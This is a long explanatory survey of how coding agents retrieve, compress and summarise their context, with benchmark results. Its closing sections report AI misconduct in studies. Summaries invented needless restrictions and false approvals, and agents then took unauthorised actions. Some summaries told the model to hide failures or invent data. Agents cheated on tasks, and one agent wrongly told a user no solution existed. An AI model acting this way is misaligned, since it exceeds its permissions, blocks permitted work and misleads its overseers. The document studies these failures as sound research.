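Retrieval ranks passages by how closely they resemble a query, treating resemblance as a sign of relevance. This goes wrong when the right passage uses different words. In Cursor's example, a developer asks where the code handles authentication, but the answer is in `middleware/session.ts`, which never contains the word "authentication". Embedding search was invented for such cases. Xue and colleagues sorted queries by the rarest word each shared with the right file, and found that embedding search beat BM25 by 0.125 in the quarter with the most common shared words but lost by 0.046 in the quarter with the rarest.

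A search can also return a wrong passage because it uses the right words. The abandoned 30-minute rule matches the question about session length as closely as the current rule does, and embedding search will find more such passages than grep because it also matches paraphrases. In the distractor experiments, near-copies of the evidence harmed small models far more than neutral text did. A search for the ten most similar passages tends to collect such near-copies, so retrieving more passages, the usual remedy for a missed one, may add the most harmful kind of text.

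In the hardest cases, the needed passage covers a different topic from the request. Suppose a user asks the login agent to add a "remember me" checkbox. One obvious solution keeps a login token in the browser's local storage, which the lead developer has forbidden. The request mentions neither storage nor tokens, so a search for it will rank dozens of passages about forms and checkboxes above the ban. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026) therefore defines relevance as what the agent needs to read next, even if another file resembles the query more. Some of its test queries have no correct file, which matters because a similarity search always returns its nearest matches, however poor.

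Training an embedding model on more questions from people doesn't reliably fix this. *Agentic-R* (2026) found that models trained for ordinary RAG did not consistently beat general-purpose ones when an agent wrote the queries. One likely reason is that agents phrase queries differently from the people whose questions the models were trained on. Another is that a passage can help an agent reach the answer without containing it. A model trained on agents' own searches beat the next best by about 2 to 3 points.

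### What helps, and how far

A program can rewrite the query before it searches. Xue and colleagues had a language model list the function names, file names and error terms that the code for each request would probably contain. Adding these to the query raised BM25's score by 0.11 to 0.19 and embedding search's by 0.03 to 0.07. BM25 then scored higher than embedding search on all four sets of Python queries, though the lead was statistically significant on only one. Adding search phrases in ordinary prose did not raise BM25 to the level of embedding search, so the benefit came from the guessed names.

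The method depends on the model guessing well. The model may have known these public projects from its training, so its guesses may be worse for a company's private code, which contains names that no model has seen. In the checkbox example, rewriting could well find the ban, because a model that drafts the code is likely to write "localStorage". It would probably miss a rule that every change to the login system needs a security review, because nothing in the code suggests a review.

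Searching in several rounds helps when one result leads to the next. But every round lengthens the history, and the agent has to recognise when to keep searching. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026) describes agents that used grep to find where a program calls a function, then stopped without opening the function.

The simplest way to handle rules that apply to every request is to load them every time instead of searching for them, as Claude Code does with a project's instruction file. The model then receives the rule even if nobody mentions its subject, but it may still not follow it. When Liu and colleagues gave their system tasks that depended on an earlier rule without mentioning it, the system retrieved the rule in all 20 cases they checked, but the reader tended not to act on it until they displayed it more prominently.

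An always-loaded file also takes up room in every call, and someone has to write the rule down first. Claude Code can instead load rules tied to a folder when the agent opens a file there, which keeps the always-loaded text short and doesn't depend on the wording of the request. This works only if the team chose the right folder, so if the agent writes the checkbox code in a new folder, the ban on local storage doesn't load.

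## How do token deletion and learned vectors shorten a prompt?

Retrieval selects passages without changing their wording. Token deletion and learned vectors shorten text a program already has, such as a tool result or a set of worked examples, without having a model summarize it. Token deletion removes words and parts of words, and the model that reads the prompt gets the rest as ordinary text. Learned vectors replace the text with lists of numbers that the model's internal layers process in place of tokens.

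### Deleting the tokens a small model can predict

A language model gives each token in a text a probability p based on the tokens before it. The token's self-information, −log₂ p, is small when the token is predictable (*Prompt Compression in the Wild*, 2026). A token with a probability of 0.95 has 0.07 bits of self-information, and one with a probability of 0.001 has about 10. In *LLMLingua*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2023) used a small model to score every token in a prompt and deleted the predictable ones, expecting a larger model to fill the gaps.

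LLMLingua first divides the token budget among the parts of the prompt. It keeps 85% of the instruction and 90% of the question, because the answer depends directly on both, and gives the rest of the budget to the worked examples. If a prompt has 100 tokens of instruction, 100 of question and 1,800 of examples, and the target is 400 tokens, the instruction and question take 85 + 90 = 175 tokens. That leaves 225 for the examples, or 12.5% of their length. LLMLingua discards whole examples first, starting with the most predictable, and then deletes single tokens from the others. It works through the text in segments of 100 tokens and scores each one with the already shortened segments as context, since the large model will read the shortened version. Without this segment-by-segment scoring, accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 79.1% to 72.9%.

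On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-3.5 solved 78.9% with 2,366 tokens of worked examples in the prompt and 77.3% after LLMLingua cut those examples to 117 tokens, a 20-fold reduction. With no examples it solved 48.8%. But a single complete example of 422 tokens gave 77.1%, so most of the original prompt was redundant. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of harder reasoning tasks, accuracy fell by 13 points after a sevenfold reduction.

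Two later versions changed how the program scores tokens. *LongLLMLingua* (2023) measures how well each document helps the small model predict the question, moves the most helpful documents to the front and keeps more of their tokens. Within a document, it keeps the tokens whose predictability increases most when the small model is given the question.

LLMLingua-2 (2024) treats token deletion as classification, as *Prompt Compression in Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) describes. A smaller network, trained on labels from a stronger model, reads the text in both directions and marks each token to keep or drop. It does not need the user's question, so a program can compress a text once and reuse the result. It is also faster than LLMLingua, taking 1,045 seconds on one set of questions where LLMLingua took 5,546.

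### Why numbers and code suffer

The first two rows of this table come from Jiang and colleagues' paper, where LLMLingua shortened the text 17-fold. The other rows show Python code compressed with LLMLingua-2.

| Original | After deletion |
|---|---|
| `Sam bought a dozen boxes, each with 30 highlighter pens inside` | `Sam bought a dozen boxes each 30 highl pens inside` |
| `He bought 12 * 30 = 360 highlighters in total.` | `He 2 3ters in` |
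| `import pathlib` | `pathlib` |
| `from cabinetry import route` | `from route` |

A reader can guess that "highl" means "highlighter". GPT-4 restored the product 360, because the numbers of boxes and pens survived elsewhere in the prompt and it could multiply them again. But a port number or checksum can't be inferred from the surrounding text. In another of the paper's examples, deletion removed the minus sign from the exponent of 0.100E-03, which makes the number a million times larger. The model listed all 32 energy levels from a table in the full prompt, but only 12 when given the compressed prompt.

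Deletion programs remove tokens that a small model can easily guess. In code, these are often tokens the syntax requires, such as `import` or a comma, and the code stops working without them. *SWE-Pruner* (2026) found that 0.29% of code samples still parsed after LLMLingua-2 and 12.4% after Selective Context, an older deletion method, compared with 87.3% after a tool that removes whole lines.

Agents that edit code have a further problem, because their edits must match the existing lines exactly. In *Skip the Compressor*, Yang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave two models 300 recent software issues and measured how many they fixed. All methods had the same token budget for each issue, averaging about 13,800 tokens for GPT-5.6 and 27,100 for Claude Opus 5.

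| What the model saw | GPT-5.6 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A few whole files and short excerpts | 43.7% | 46.7% |
| Functions and blocks of code (LongCodeZip) | 37.3% | 36.0% |
| Code shortened by LongLLMLingua | 35.0% | 29.0% |
| Code shortened by LLMLingua-2 | 30.0% | 40.3% |

The compressors usually kept the right files, but only 70.7% of the patches GPT-5.6 wrote from LLMLingua-2's output could be applied to the real code, compared with 98.0% for whole files. To isolate the effect of deleting tokens, Yang and colleagues removed a fifth of the tokens from every line of the whole-file prompts, and the share of issues GPT-5.6 fixed fell by 9.7 percentage points. When LongCodeZip, which removes entire blocks, started from the same well-chosen files, GPT-5.6 fixed 44.7% of issues, so removing blocks did no harm.

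The models in this test had one attempt and could not open files. An agent could reread the original, but it would have to notice the damage and take another step. But complete agents also did poorly with compressed histories in AppWorld, where they carry out tasks in simulated apps. The small model Qwen3.5-9B completed 32.1% of tasks with its full history, 5.4% with LLMLingua and 7.1% with LLMLingua-2, according to *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026).

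### Keeping whole sentences

A program can avoid broken words and numbers by keeping or dropping whole sentences. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PC-SubMax*, treat this as an optimisation problem. Their program looks for the set of sentences S that fits the token budget B and has the highest value of

λ₁ · coverage(S) + λ₂ · diversity(S) + λ₃ · relevance(S) − λ₄ · tokens(S)/B.

Coverage is the share of the original text's vocabulary that appears in S. Relevance is the sum of the sentences' cosine similarities to the question. Diversity is higher when the sentences' vectors point in different directions, so a near-copy adds less than a new topic. Two identical sentences score ln 3 ≈ 1.10 for diversity, and two unrelated ones score 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39. This helps when repeated session-length discussions fill a retrieval shortlist. Finding the best set would take too long, so the program adds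 one sentence at a time, choosing the one with the greatest gain per token. It also checks at each stage whether a single larger sentence would do better. Zhang and colleagues proved that the selected set has at least half the best set's value, before the token penalty.

They tested it with Qwen3-VL-32B as the reader. The table shows scores out of 100.

| Task | Share of tokens to keep | LLMLingua | LLMLingua-2 | PC-SubMax |
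|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 20% | 86.9 | 76.5 | 91.8 |
| HotpotQA (questions needing several documents) | 20% | 38.8 | 55.0 | 56.4 |
| HotpotQA | 50% | 44.2 | 71.9 | 73.2 |
| LongBench (long documents) | 20% | – | 25.9 | 40.9 |

PC-SubMax scored highest in every row, but on GSM8K its prompts were longer than LLMLingua's (96 tokens compared with 79). Zhang and colleagues also tuned the weights for each task. They gave no scores for uncompressed prompts, so the table can't show how much compression reduced accuracy. It does show that accuracy falls quickly as compression increases, with PC-SubMax's HotpotQA score dropping by 17 points between keeping half the tokens and keeping a fifth.

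Other tests had similar results. *Compression Method Matters* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison by Jha and colleagues in which selecting sentences often beat deleting tokens, with up to tenfold compression and little loss. Milder deletion doesn't need a scoring model. *Lexical Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2026) used fixed word rules to remove about 30% of tokens, and GPT-4o-mini's answers stayed close in meaning to its answers to the full prompts (similarity of 0.91 out of 1). A similar answer can still be wrong, and the method did worst on commonsense reasoning.

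### Replacing text with vectors

A model looks up a vector for each token before processing it. The vocabulary is finite, but the model's layers can process any vector of the right length. A soft token is a vector that matches no word in the vocabulary and can carry information from many tokens. In 2023, Mu, Li and Goodman trained a model to condense a prompt into the internal vectors of a few special tokens, which they called gist tokens. Several later methods also trained a model or a separate compressor to produce such vectors.

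He and colleagues' method, ASTC, needs no training. It works on models that combine attention with layers that keep a running state S and update it at every token. From the state and the token's key k, such a layer predicts the token's value v, and then corrects the state by the difference

r = v − α · S · k,

where α is the share of the old state that the layer retains. A small r means that the token told the model little it had not already absorbed. ASTC also checks whether the state can still reproduce the value at the end of the tool result, because later tokens may have overwritten it. Partway through the model's layers, it averages groups of tokens that pass both tests into soft tokens. Numbers, identifiers and other exact values that it recognises stay as ordinary tokens.

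With ASTC, Qwen3.5-9B completed 33.3% of the AppWorld tasks, against 32.1% with full context, with 19% less attention work. On OfficeBench, a set of office tasks, the success rate rose from 48.4% to 54.7% with 60% less attention work. The larger Qwen3.8-27B completed 78.0% of the AppWorld tasks, against 78.6% with full context, with 36% less attention work. Most of the benefit came from choosing the right tokens to drop. When He and colleagues deleted the selected tokens without replacing them with soft tokens, the small model still completed 32.7% of the tasks. When they stopped protecting exact values, it completed only 20.8%.

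*REMORY* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) supplements a written summary with soft tokens. When an agent compacts its history, a second network reads the history and the summary and produces up to 4,096 soft tokens, which the program places after the summary. The network first compresses each block of up to 1,024 tokens into 64 vectors, and further rounds of compression keep the total within the limit. In training, the network first learns to produce vectors from which the main model can repeat a passage. It then learns to produce vectors that, together with the summary, make the main model's next reply resemble the one it would give with the full history. The main model doesn't change.

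Xia and colleagues tested whether Qwen3.8-27B could report the main points of a document collection and cite the right sources. With the full text, about 97,000 tokens, it scored 43.4 out of 100. It got the same score with a summary plus soft tokens (learned vectors), which took up about 5,000 positions in all. The summary alone gave 39.8, as did a longer summary with as much room as the soft tokens. Adding the soft tokens to the summary made the model's citations more accurate, but it recovered few more of the main points.

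Agents improved as well:

| Benchmark | Model | Summary only | Summary and soft tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | Qwen3.8-27B | 35.5 | 45.3 |
| JobBench (professional tasks) | Qwen3.8-27B | 33.4 | 41.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | Qwen3.8-27B | 71.9 | 76.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GLM-5.3-Flash | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | Qwen3.8-27B | 74.0 | 77.0 |
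| BrowseComp | GLM-5.3-Flash | 84.9 | 89.0 |

The first two rows are averages of five runs, and the others come from single runs. Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, so its gains amount to three or four tasks. On Terminal-Bench and BrowseComp, the agents with soft tokens also made 25% to 50% fewer tool errors. Xia and colleagues report lower costs per task on most benchmarks, but their figures leave out the cost of running the second network.

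### Shrinking the KV cache

A third approach shortens the KV cache directly. When a model processes a new token, each attention head produces a query vector q and compares it with the keys of all earlier tokens, the rows of a matrix K. The head then mixes the values of those tokens, the rows of V, in proportion to the match. The result is softmax(q·Kᵀ)·V, where softmax is the function that turns the scores into shares. Zweiger, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching*, replace the T rows of K and V with a much smaller number t. They keep some keys C₁, add a correction β to each key's score, and compute new values C₂ so that

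softmax(q·C₁ᵀ + β)·C₂ ≈ softmax(q·Kᵀ)·V.

The corrections are there because tokens added later compete with the compacted part for attention. Suppose two earlier tokens have identical keys, and values of 10 and 20. The program can keep one key with the value 15. If it stops there, the single key gets half the weight that the pair had. With β = ln 2, the key counts double (e^(s + ln 2) = 2e^s for any score s), and the result is exactly the same as before, whatever tokens come later. Real keys are rarely identical, so the program looks for the best approximation in four steps:

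1. It collects sample queries by having the model repeat the text and, in the slower versions, respond to a few general prompts about it.
2. It keeps the keys that receive the most attention from these queries, or adds keys one by one to match the original total weight as closely as possible.
3. It finds the corrections β with a least-squares fit, so that the kept keys together have the same total weight as the originals.
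4. It finds the values C₂ with a second least-squares fit, which has a direct solution, (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY. Here X holds the attention shares of the kept keys for each sample query, and Y holds the original outputs.

Every attention head repeats steps 2 to 4. Some heads need more keys than others, so Zweiger and colleagues decide once per model how to divide the budget among heads.

On questions about research papers, Qwen3-4B scored 0.444 with the full cache, 0.416 with 5% of it and 0.338 with 1%. It scored 0.219 with a written summary 5% as long as the text and 0.104 with no text. The method lost accuracy faster on patient records, which pack many facts into little space. Going by the timings of its steps, the fastest version takes about 15 seconds to compress a 60,000-token text for Gemma-3-12B on one GPU, and the most thorough takes about 12 minutes. The largest model tested had 12 billion parameters.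 Latent Briefing, a way to pass a parent agent's context to a sub-agent, builds on this method.

### Limits in practice

A developer who can use a model only through a provider's text interface can delete tokens or select sentences, but can't insert vectors or edit the KV cache. Zhang and colleagues therefore separate "black-box" methods, which produce ordinary text, from "white-box" methods, which need access to the model's internals. The vector methods in this section are all white-box, so in practice only providers and people who run open-weight models can use them.

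People can't read the vectors. A developer who sees `from route` knows that something is missing, but can't tell whether 4,096 soft tokens preserve the ban on local storage. Both soft-token methods therefore keep some readable text. In REMORY, the agent still has the summary and can look up the exact history, and ASTC leaves the exact values it recognises in place. The vectors also work only with the model they were made for, so Xia and colleagues had to train one network for Qwen and another for GLM.

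Like compaction, token deletion changes cached text, so it saves money only if enough later calls reuse the shorter version. If a program deletes half the tokens throughout a cached history of 100,000, the remaining 50,000 are billed as new text at full price. With cached input at a tenth of that price, the call costs 40,000 full-price tokens more than resending the history. Each later call saves 5,000, so the agent needs eight of them to break even. If cached input costs a twentieth, it needs 18. A program that reselects tokens for each new question changes the prompt every time and may never break even. It is safer to compress a tool result once, before it enters the history, and then leave it unchanged. ASTC similarly compresses only new text and reuses the rest of the cache. Attention Matching avoids rereading the text, but Zweiger and colleagues say that fitting it into the prefix caching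 of existing serving software still requires significant work.

Like compaction, these methods often have to shorten text before it is clear what the model will need, which can hurt performance. When Zhang and colleagues removed relevance to the question from PC-SubMax, its HotpotQA score fell by 22 to 31 points. LLMLingua-2 and Attention Matching both work without the question, and Attention Matching's sample queries only approximate what the model will need. *Paritok-4B* (2026) argues that coding agents have an advantage here, because the program has access to the agent's current goal and can use it to decide what to keep. This helps with the agent's next step, but not with keeping a rule it may need an hour later.

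## How do agents trim or summarise their own history, and what is lost?

Most coding agents shorten their history by dropping old messages, replacing old tool results with a placeholder, or having a model write a summary, rather than by deleting single tokens. The first three methods all work through a provider's ordinary text interface.

### Methods, triggers and depth

Truncation removes the oldest messages until the history is short enough, leaving an exact record of the latest steps. Tool-result clearing keeps the agent's own messages, so the login agent could still see that it ran the tests, but not what they printed. Summarising replaces all of the history, or only the older part, with text that a model writes. A summary can include something from every stage of the work, but it takes an extra model call, and the model can omit details or get them wrong. Agents often combine methods,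 for example by clearing tool results before summarising.

The trigger sets when compaction happens. It is usually a number of tokens, although a program can also clear an old tool result at every step. The depth D is the share of the history that compaction removes:

D = 1 − (tokens after) / (tokens before).

Suppose the agent compacts when its history reaches 100,000 tokens, and each step adds 3,000. At a depth of 0.3, compaction frees 30,000 tokens, and the agent must compact again after 10 steps. At 0.7 it has room for about 23 steps, but each compaction loses more than twice as much text.

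The model follows a standing instruction on what to include in a summary. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reprints the one from Codex CLI, which calls for progress and key decisions, constraints and user preferences, next steps, and any data needed to continue. Codex then places a note before the summary explaining that another language model started the task. According to *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026), Pi uses similar fixed headings, but its summariser doesn't receive the agent's earlier reasoning.

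Satish and colleagues compared how three coding agents were set up in September 2026:

| Agent | What it does | Trigger | What stays word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Summarises the older half of its log | 80 logged events by default, or a token limit | The first few and the latest events |
| Gemini CLI | Shortens tool results, then summarises the older part under fixed headings | Half the context window by default | The last 30% |
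| Claude Code | Clears tool results, then summarises the history under fixed headings | Close to the limit (97% of a million-token window) | Nothing |

The coding agents Codex and Cline compact at 90% of the context window by default. The entry for Claude Code may be out of date. In November, Woolford and Suzuki quoted a message in which Claude Code tells the model that its most recent messages are preserved verbatim. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that Codex warns users after a compaction that long threads and repeated compactions can make the model less accurate.

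The largest dataset on compaction in daily use comes from GitHub Copilot. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.5 million sessions by 3.2 million users in the United States during the first week of June 2026. Only 7.8% of sessions compacted, but they accounted for 44.2% of all tokens. Most of them compacted once, and the maximum was 40 times. The median compaction started when the history filled 66% of the window and removed 72.8% of the prompt. Triggers clustered near 50%, 65%, 80% and 100% of the window, partly because Copilot uses different settings for different models.

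The median compaction also took about 22% of the time the agent spent on the user's request. On the next call, the share of the prompt that came from the cache fell by a median of 66.1%, so the provider had to process most of the shortened prompt from scratch. As the earlier cost calculation showed, an agent recovers that expense only if it still has enough work to do.

### A comparison of 65 settings

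Satish and colleagues ran the broadest controlled comparison of these methods, testing 65 combinations of method, trigger and depth in nearly 35,000 runs. They used three open-weight models, GLM-4.7-Flash, Devstral-Small-2-24B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The agents attempted 100 software issues from SWE-bench Verified and 40 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 1.0, three times each. The instructions and task description always stayed in the prompt.

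The researchers set the triggers by running each model with its full history and recording how long its prompts became. In the main comparison, an agent compacted when its history passed a length that about 85% of those runs had reached. On SWE-bench this length was 15,000 tokens for Qwen, 21,000 for Devstral and 13,000 for GLM. Methods with an adjustable depth aimed to remove half the history. The table shows the share of issues fixed and the estimated input cost as a share of the cost with full context.

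| Method | Qwen: fixed | Qwen: bill | Devstral: fixed | Devstral: bill | GLM: fixed | GLM: bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 53.0% | 1.00 | 55.7% | 1.00 | 41.0% | 1.00 |
| Truncation | 44.3% | 0.87 | 55.7% | 0.89 | 38.3% | 0.78 |
| Clearing at the trigger | 53.7% | 0.71 | 53.0% | 0.88 | 38.7% | 0.70 |
| Clearing at every step | 51.3% | 0.95 | 38.7% | 0.91 | 41.3% | 0.78 |
| Summary of the whole history | 42.0% | 0.93 | 52.7% | 0.85 | 28.3% | 0.64 |
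| Clearing, then summary | 52.0% | 0.82 | 54.3% | 0.92 | 36.3% | 0.76 |

For Qwen, clearing at the trigger was best on every measure. It kept the success rate, cut the cost by 29% and finished in 79% of the time. Summarising the whole history used about as few tokens, but the share of issues fixed was 11 percentage points lower and the cost fell by only 7%. Clearing at every step barely saved money, because changing the prompt on each call invalidates part of the cache. The costs are estimates that exclude output and assume cached input is priced at a tenth of new input. Satish and colleagues ran the models on their own machines, with prefix caching switched off for Qwen.

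The ranking of methods changed with the model. Clearing old tool results at every step scored 7 points higher than truncation with Qwen. With Devstral, it scored 17 points lower than truncation and took 42% longer than keeping the full context. On SWE-bench, keeping the latest steps word for word, instead of summarising everything under fixed headings, added 6.7 to 8.7 points across all three models. Clearing old tool results before writing such a summary added 7.7 to 9.7 points.

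On Terminal-Bench, 11 of the 12 compaction methods in the main comparison lowered Qwen's success rate by 5 to 13 points. Most cut token use to between 25% and 40% of the full-context figure, but the runs took longer, in some cases by 80%. Satish and colleagues suspect that an agent fixing an issue can recover what it needs from the code, while command-line work depends more on earlier output. The low compaction triggers, only 3,000 to 4,000 tokens on this benchmark, probably also contributed. With truncation, Qwen compacted about nine times per run on tasks it solved, compared with fewer than two on SWE-bench. In Copilot, the median compaction starts when the context window is two-thirds full, so these losses are a poor guide to what its users experience.

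The researchers also varied the trigger and the depth on 25 of the SWE-bench issues. Raising Qwen's trigger from 10,000 to 20,000 tokens reduced compactions per run from 4.85 to 1.15 and raised the success rate for every method. With whole-history summaries, success rose from 50.7% to 62.7%, and the cost fell from 10% above that of keeping the full context to 8% below it. Raising the depth from 0.3 to 0.7 lowered success with truncation from 61.3% to 50.7% but raised it with whole-history summaries from 50.7% to 60.0%. Deeper truncation throws away more recent work, while a deeper summary leaves more room, so the agent summarises less often.

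Two methods can fix a similar number of issues without fixing the same ones. Qwen with clearing and a summary fixed 52 of the 100 issues in at least two of three attempts, against 53 with full context. But the 52 included seven that it missed with full context, and left out eight that it fixed with full context. Some of this difference would occur between any two sets of runs, because an agent's attempts vary.

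Using a cheaper model to summarise an agent's history can reduce the number of issues the agent fixes. When Qwen wrote its own whole-history summaries, it fixed 53.3% of the 25 issues. With summaries from the smaller Qwen3.5-9B it fixed 37.3%, and with Gemma-4-12B 28.0%. Clearing the tool results before summarising made the choice of summariser matter much less, with fix rates of 68.0%, 62.7% and 66.7% respectively.

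### Stronger models on longer tasks

In 2025, Lindenbauer and colleagues compared clearing with model-written summaries on SWE-bench Verified and found that clearing fixed as many issues without costing more. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) note in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that those runs were fairly short and that both methods kept the original task in the prompt.

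Salle and colleagues tested stronger models on tasks that take hours, such as reproducing a machine-learning paper or rebuilding a program from scratch. They ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the same coding agent, OpenCode, and set compaction to start at various thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. Each summary replaced the whole history, including the user's first message. At the lowest threshold, GPT-5.4 compacted an average of 15 times per run and GPT-5.3-Codex 28 times.

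Changing the token count that triggers compaction made no measurable difference to Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, scored 0.38 out of 1 on paper reproduction with the lowest trigger and about 0.60 with triggers of 260,000 tokens or more. Gemini rarely compacted, so its runs provide little evidence. No method beat the default, in which the model summarises its own work. Clearing old tool results before summarising came close, but saving the full history to a file that the agent could open did not help.

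Some savings lowered performance. On paper reproduction, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43 when Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, wrote the summaries, and by the same amount when the summariser did not receive the older reasoning. Opus 4.6 showed no measurable loss in either case. Salle and colleagues ran each task only twice per setting and used only three papers, so they could have missed small effects.

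The researchers think their benchmarks make compaction look harmless because the goal never changes, no user adds instructions along the way, and the agent can reread its progress in files. Compaction did worse in *CompAct-Bench* (2026), which keeps only 10% of the history and uses search, coding and office tasks that the agent reliably solves before compaction. The agent then failed a substantial share of them, even when the strongest models, including Claude Opus 5, wrote the summaries. This test is unusually hard, since only 6.1% of Copilot's compactions removed 90% or more of the prompt. It also can't show any gains from a shorter history, because it uses only tasks the agent could already solve.

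### Repeated work and lost decisions

Final scores don't always show what happens just after a compaction. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in AppWorld, where an agent can always recover lost facts by querying the simulated apps again. The researchers stopped a MiniMax-M3 agent at each of 590 compactions, restored the apps to the same state, and let it continue several times with the recent history and several times with the new summary.

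With the summary, the agent ran into more errors from its first action onward. On average, its first action produced 0.108 more errors or blocked calls than with the recent history. From the second action onward, the agent also repeated more of its earlier calls.

The researchers also measured how far compaction changed the agent's choice of next action, on a scale where 0 means the same choices as with the full history and 1 means no overlap. The difference was 0.149 when the latest stretch of work stayed word for word, 0.233 when it was summarised and 0.289 when it was left out. Compared with leaving it out, summarising it reduced the difference by 0.056, about 40% of the 0.140 reduction from keeping the exact text.

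This helps explain why truncation, which keeps recent steps exact, did as well as summaries or slightly better when the limit was 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. Summaries did clearly better only at the smallest limit, where the agent solved 72.8% of tasks with them and 42.2% with truncation. Both methods did worse than full context. Tighter limits also made the agent less consistent, so it solved some tasks in one run and failed them in the next.

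Agents with summaries were also worse at recognising that they had finished. Min and colleagues resampled the last decision in each run with different contexts. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, the agent ended the task in 44.6% of samples after a summary and 77.2% after truncation, compared with 66.6% with the full history.

An agent can also lose a decision it has made but not yet carried out. Woolford and Suzuki found an example in a Pi session where another model played the user. The user wanted to copy text with the mouse without picking up stray line breaks and spaces. The agent, running Qwen3.8-27B, worked out how to clean the text inside Pi's own copying function, but recorded this decision only in its reasoning. After the history filled up and went through compaction, the agent built a workaround and wrongly told the user that Pi offered no way to change what the mouse copied.

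The researchers replayed the session from just before that compaction. The agent followed its original plan in all 15 runs without compaction, 13 of 35 with Pi's default summary, 12 of 35 with pi-vcc, and 24 of 35 with the researchers' own method. Pi-vcc is an add-on that shortens the history by fixed rules. The researchers' method keeps every user message and all of the agent's visible prose word for word, cuts each tool call to one line and lets the agent search the saved session. When that search could no longer reach the old reasoning, the agent still followed its original plan in 40 of 70 runs. The agent's visible prose therefore preserved part of the decision without stating it.

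The contrast was sharper with GPT-6.1 Terra, a hosted model. The agent kept the plan in 14 of 20 runs with the researchers' method (again without access to the old reasoning) and in none of 20 with Pi's summary. All of Pi's summaries described the session as a finished investigation that had found no solution.

This is a single case, and the researchers tested their own method on it. They also chose a session that had gone wrong under pi-vcc, which partly accounts for pi-vcc's poor result. This selection bias affects the result for Pi's summary less, because that summary played no part in the original failure.

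### Dropped constraints

Summarising can lose information that is recorded nowhere else. In Salle and colleagues' program-building tasks, the first message set three rules against cheating, which banned copying the original program, accessing the internet and building on the original's code. The summary instructions explicitly called for constraints that should persist, but the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules on average, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary builds on the one before, so a rule that drops out rarely returns. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

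In these runs, cheating began before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't explain why it started. But the agent was later working without rules its user had set.

The study also examined 44 real coding sessions with Claude Code, from which a model extracted 269 constraints stated by users. The next summary preserved 81% of them. It lost 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions on how to work and 36.8% of the limits on what to change or do. A summariser mainly keeps what the agent needs to continue, and an agent can continue without knowing what it must not do.

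The ban on keeping login tokens in local storage is a limit of this kind. If the developer states it only in conversation, and each summary has a 36.8% chance of losing it, the ban has a 63% chance of surviving one compaction, a 40% chance of surviving two and a 25% chance of surviving three. The sessions did not test whether the chance of loss stays the same each time.

### Rules and approvals that nobody gave

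Summaries can also contain rules that never existed. In one case OpenAI reported from training, a model followed task restrictions it had invented in an earlier summary. In a second report, OpenAI flagged summaries containing instructions to hide failures or invent missing data. These made up 2.15% of compaction summaries for one model in training and 0.27% for another.

Chu (2026) describes both reports in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* and measures how often summaries invent permissions or requirements when nobody is trying to mislead the model. The agents worked on made-up tasks such as cleaning up customer records, publishing reports and changing code. For each task, a ledger listed which actions were allowed, which needed approval and which were forbidden. After compaction, the agent continued with only the system prompt and its own summary. A rule-based program flagged suspicious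 sentences, and two instances of Claude Opus 5.5 compared them with the ledger and the history.

Chu tested two small open-weight models on new versions of the tasks:

| | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries examined | 1,044 | 1,094 |
| With a restriction that nobody had set | 13 (1.2%) | 26 (2.4%) |
| With an approval that did not exist | 1 (0.1%) | 14 (1.3%) |

The true rates may be higher, because the Claude instances read only the flagged summaries. In a sample of 60 items, a human reader also found errors in 12 that the instances had not confirmed.

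Summaries misstated approvals in several ways. In one task, the agent was free to publish to an internal wiki, but its summary listed requesting approval as the next step. In another, the agent asked to publish to the wrong place and the system rejected the request, which the summary recorded as a general need for approval. When a summary falsely stated that the agent had approval, often someone had given permission and later withdrawn it, and the summary omitted the withdrawal.

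To test whether such sentences change what an agent does, Chu restored each task to the moment of compaction and ran it four times with the original summary and four times with neutral filler in place of the doubtful sentences. In the prespecified main test for invented restrictions, the agent asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original summary and 119 with the filler, not a significant difference. A follow-up found a small effect that depended heavily on a few tasks. Stating the true permission cut requests to 43 of 148. Many of these agents had lost track of which target they could use, and deleting a false sentence doesn't restore that information.

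False approvals had a clearer effect. Across two sets of runs, agents took unauthorised actions in 24 of 120 runs with the original summary, 7 of 120 with the filler and none with the full history. Chu pooled these sets after seeing the results, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 of 48. False approvals are the more dangerous error in an agent with real permissions, since an unnecessary request for approval only causes a delay.

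Many of the invented restrictions seem to have arisen before the agents wrote the summary. The system prompt contained the sentence "Some actions need approval," and the agents often guessed in their reasoning that an ordinary action might be one of them. Chu replaced the sentence with one explaining that only actions named in the rules or the user's request need approval. On new tasks, the share of summaries with an invented restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, while the agents still asked for necessary approvals about as often as before. The new sentence is safe only where someone has written down every required approval. Chu's main results come from models with at most 21 billion parameters, so the rates may differ for the models in commercial agents.

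### Checking summaries and training models to write them

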